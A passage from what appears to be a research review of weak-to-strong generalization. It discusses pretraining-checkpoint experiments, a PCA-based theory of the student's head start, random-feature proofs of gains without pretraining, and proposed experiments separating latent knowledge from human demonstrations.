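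On image datasets where the location, hospital or time period changed, RAVEN improved on the best alternative method by 55 percent. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though the student had no correct labels to show which supervisor that was. But if all the supervisors mislabelled an item in the same way, RAVEN would treat it as easy because they agreed, and the student would learn from it first.

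### Testing language models during pretraining

Yao and colleagues studied when weak-to-strong generalization appears as a language model learns. They used 154 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining) from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models from the same two families with about 1 billion parameters.

One task was to predict which of two replies people had preferred for helpfulness, and the other was to predict which was more harmless. Each dataset supplied 4,000 correctly labelled examples, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. The students trained for one epoch, and the researchers averaged the results over five random seeds.

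Students from the earliest checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones improved quickly, overtook the supervisors, and then levelled off with some fluctuation. The pattern was similar in both model families and on both datasets.

The early failures are not very surprising, because the model had barely learned to use language when they occurred. In Pythia-6.9B, they covered roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which span only about 3 percent of pretraining, since Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. At that stage, the model had more parameters than its supervisor but was hardly stronger in any useful sense.

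The rise in accuracy is also hard to interpret without the ceiling. Suppose a supervisor scores 60 percent throughout, while the student rises from 62 to 66 percent and the ceiling from 64 to 72. The student gains 4 points, but its PGR is 0.5 both times. The main evidence from Yao and colleagues is plots of student accuracy against supervisor accuracy, and we can't tell from these plots whether a student uses weak labels better or its ceiling has risen.

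They also trained linear probes on the models' activations, using correct labels, to see how directly each checkpoint represented the concept. Students did better where these probes were more accurate. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a linear fit explains. The comparison column uses pretraining evaluation loss, a general measure of how well a model predicts text.

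| Model and task | Linear probe, R² | Evaluation loss, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In three of the four cases, the probe was a much better guide than general ability to predict text. This suggests that the student benefits from a clear representation of the particular concept, not just from being a better language model.

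However, the probe correlations cover only the first 50 checkpoints, when both quantities rise sharply, and any two things that improve early in training will be correlated. In the OLMo harmlessness runs, the correlation was 0.75 (R² = 0.56), but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the checkpoints, was 0.39. Much of the fit probably comes from the difference between a few very poor checkpoints and the rest. A probe trained on correct labels is also a simple strong ceiling, so part of the finding may be that students score higher when their ceilings are higher.

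### A theory of the head start

Yao and colleagues explain these results with a simplified mathematical model. Inputs vary randomly in *d* dimensions, with extra variation of strength λ along one hidden direction, *v*. The correct answer is a function, such as *z*³ − 3*z*, of the input's component *z* along a possibly different direction, *v*<sub>\*</sub>. This function has no simple overall trend to guide a learner whose estimate of *v*<sub>\*</sub> is still far off.

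The theory models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. With enough data and a large enough λ, this direction is close to *v*. The student starts with this direction, and the weak labels determine only its sign.

Starting near *v* helps only if *v* is close to *v*<sub>\*</sub>. Their alignment, ρ, is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the student needs a starting alignment of 0.7 and pretraining has as many examples as dimensions. By the theory's formula, ρ must be just over 0.70 if the hidden direction is strong (λ = 15), but about 0.90 if it is weak (λ = 2), because pretraining then finds *v* less accurately.

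In a region around *v*<sub>\*</sub>, training pulls the student towards the truth more strongly than the supervisor's errors pull it away, except very close to the truth. A student that starts in this region stays there with high probability. A random starting direction has an alignment of only about 1/√*d*, which is close to zero when *d* is large. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to *d*, even if the labels are correct.

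**The floor.** The student's error is the squared distance between its direction and *v*<sub>\*</sub>. Leaving out a term that vanishes as *d* grows, the theory limits the expected error to

$$q\,(2-2\tau)+(1-q)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

The edge of the region has alignment τ, so a student's starting error is at most 2 − 2τ. The weight *q* starts at 1 and shrinks during training, which moves the limit towards the floor, the expression in large brackets. The first part of the floor comes from the noise in individual training steps, where δ sets the step size and *G* the amount of noise. The second part comes from the supervisor's bias, φ, relative to the strength of the pull towards the truth, μ.

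For example, if τ is 0.7, the error starts at 0.6 or less. If φ/μ is 0.2 and the noise contributes 0.02, the floor is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. More training can bring the limit closer to 0.10 but not below it, which fits the levelling off in the language models.

For three example functions, the region the proof guarantees extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, whereas an alignment of 0.7 is about 46 degrees away. Simulations suggest that the real region extends to around 50 degrees.

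A more serious limitation is that the theory guarantees a student will outperform its supervisor only if the student is already closer to the truth before it trains on any weak labels. The weak labels exert no pull on a student at the supervisor's own direction, because it already fits them perfectly. If that direction lay inside the region, φ/μ would have to be at least the supervisor's distance from the truth, and the floor would be at least twice the supervisor's error. The formula can therefore guarantee a gain only when the supervisor lies outside the region, and so farther from the truth than the student, which starts inside.

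This resembles the problem of the untrained baseline on the language tasks. However, the guarantee does not cover every case in which a student beats its supervisor. In one simulation, a student that started further from the truth than its supervisor still overtook it with a suitable learning rate. In another, very long training brought students back towards the supervisor's level, as expected from the imitation saliency argument.

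### Demonstrations or latent structure?

Demonstrations are unnecessary in this theory because principal component analysis uses only unlabelled inputs. The student's initial advantage therefore comes entirely from the structure of the data. If real pretraining works similarly, a superhuman model's latent knowledge could be easy to elicit, as long as the relevant concept is among the most prominent patterns the model has learned.

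But as with unsupervised elicitation, the most prominent pattern may be what people believe instead of what is true. The student would then start near the human simulator. In the theory's terms, λ would be high, so pretraining would find *v* easily, but ρ would be low.

The improvement from early to late checkpoints is as compatible with leakage as with latent structure, so the checkpoint experiments can't show which caused it. Between those checkpoints, a model learns grammar and facts, but it is also trained on many more conversations in which people help, refuse, insult and correct each other, and people constantly demonstrate helpfulness and harmlessness in such writing.

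Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. Their results support this in the practical sense that a student needs to have learned something relevant. They acknowledge that principal component analysis may not capture how large models learn, and that they tested only preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, not mathematics or code.

### Gains without any pretraining

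In some simple models, a student can beat its supervisor even though it starts with no knowledge. Medvedev and colleagues proved this in 2025 for random feature networks, which have one layer of random, fixed neurons and train only the weights that combine the neurons' outputs. The strong student has more neurons than the weak supervisor, so it can represent more functions.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out how large the gain can be. The supervisor trains on correct labels and learns them as well as its limited width allows. The student has unlimited width, starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's answers, with as much data as it needs.

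The student learns different patterns in those answers at different speeds. After training time *t*, it has learned a share

$$1-e^{-\psi t}$$

of a pattern, where ψ is larger for patterns that the network represents strongly, which are typically the simpler ones. If ψ*t* is 5 for the pattern that makes up the correct answer, the student has learned over 99 percent of it. If ψ*t* is 0.05 for the finer patterns that make up most of the supervisor's mistakes, it has learned about 5 percent of those. Stopping at that point keeps most of the signal and leaves out most of the mistakes.

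Measured as a fraction of the target function's size, the student's error is at best about the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01. A student of unlimited width could reach zero error with correct labels, so this is a PGR of about 0.9 in terms of error, without any pretraining.

Oliveira and Paquette prove the result for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They assume that real networks follow these formulas, and their simulations support this. The full gain occurs when the correct answer consists of patterns of a single level of complexity. When it mixes several levels, the student may need to stop at different times for different parts, and the gain can be smaller.

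Training has to stop early, because a student that trains forever reproduces the supervisor exactly. The best stopping time depends on the complexity of the correct answer and on the supervisor's error, neither of which someone would know without correct labels.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also do without a stronger student. The supervisor and student are the same kind of linear regression, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor fits noisy but otherwise correct labels, then labels *m* new inputs for the student.

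The student can still do better if *m* is in the right range. With too few labels, it learns too little of the signal. If there are at least as many labels as model coefficients, they determine every coefficient and the student becomes an exact copy. In between, the student has to leave out part of the supervisor's answer, and it gains if that part contains more noise than signal. Depending on the data and the noise, the useful range of *m* can be every value below the number of coefficients, a single interval or two separate intervals.

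Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more random features than its supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out then depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. They also cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found in language models that adding labels from the teacher eventually eliminates the student's gain, even when the two models differ greatly in ability. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' point that unlimited naive finetuning should end in imitation.

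Yao and colleagues point out that these proofs don't contradict the claim that pretraining is essential for language models. In their own theory, the student has limited examples and must learn a function that is very hard to learn from scratch, whereas the random feature student has unlimited data and a function that its fixed neurons can already represent.

The proofs show that a positive PGR doesn't by itself establish leakage, because a student in these models can improve on its supervisor without any prior knowledge to elicit, whether latent or demonstrated. It gains because something about its training keeps it from learning all of the supervisor's noise. Some of the gain in the AlexNet experiment might have the same cause. Researchers could check by training a new linear classifier on AlexNet's own features with AlexNet's labels. That student would have no knowledge its supervisor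 lacked, so any gain would come from filtering out errors.

Such filtering does not fix misconceptions that humans share. If a misconception is a simpler pattern than the truth, stopping training early would preserve the misconception and leave out the correct answer.

### Skills learned without human examples

No published experiment appears to have used weak labels to elicit a skill that a strong model learned without human examples, through reinforcement learning or self-play. No one appears to have removed demonstrations of a concept from a language model's pretraining data and then measured weak-to-strong generalization on that concept, either. The experiment with AlexNet and DINO is the closest substitute.

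Researchers could start with a board game. They could train one network purely by self-play and another to predict the moves in human games, then finetune both on a weak player's judgements about positions. If both networks had the same ceiling but the self-play network had a much lower PGR, that would be good evidence that human examples make a skill easier to elicit.

Self-play networks usually learn to estimate who is winning, so testing them on that would be too easy. A better test would use a concept the network must account for in play but was never trained to output, such as whether a particular piece is trapped.

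Researchers could pretrain two copies of a language model on the same text, but remove from one copy's data all passages in which people judge, say, whether code is secure. They would replace those passages with other text of the same length and difficulty. Both copies would still train on plenty of secure and insecure code, so each could learn the difference from the code alone.

Filtering would probably remove knowledge along with demonstrations, and either loss could lower the filtered student's score. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the ceilings, which are the scores the models reach when trained on correct labels. If the filtered model reached the same ceiling but had a lower PGR with weak labels, the knowledge would still be there, and the missing demonstrations would have made it harder to elicit. If both the ceiling and the student's score fell, the model might simply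 have learned less.
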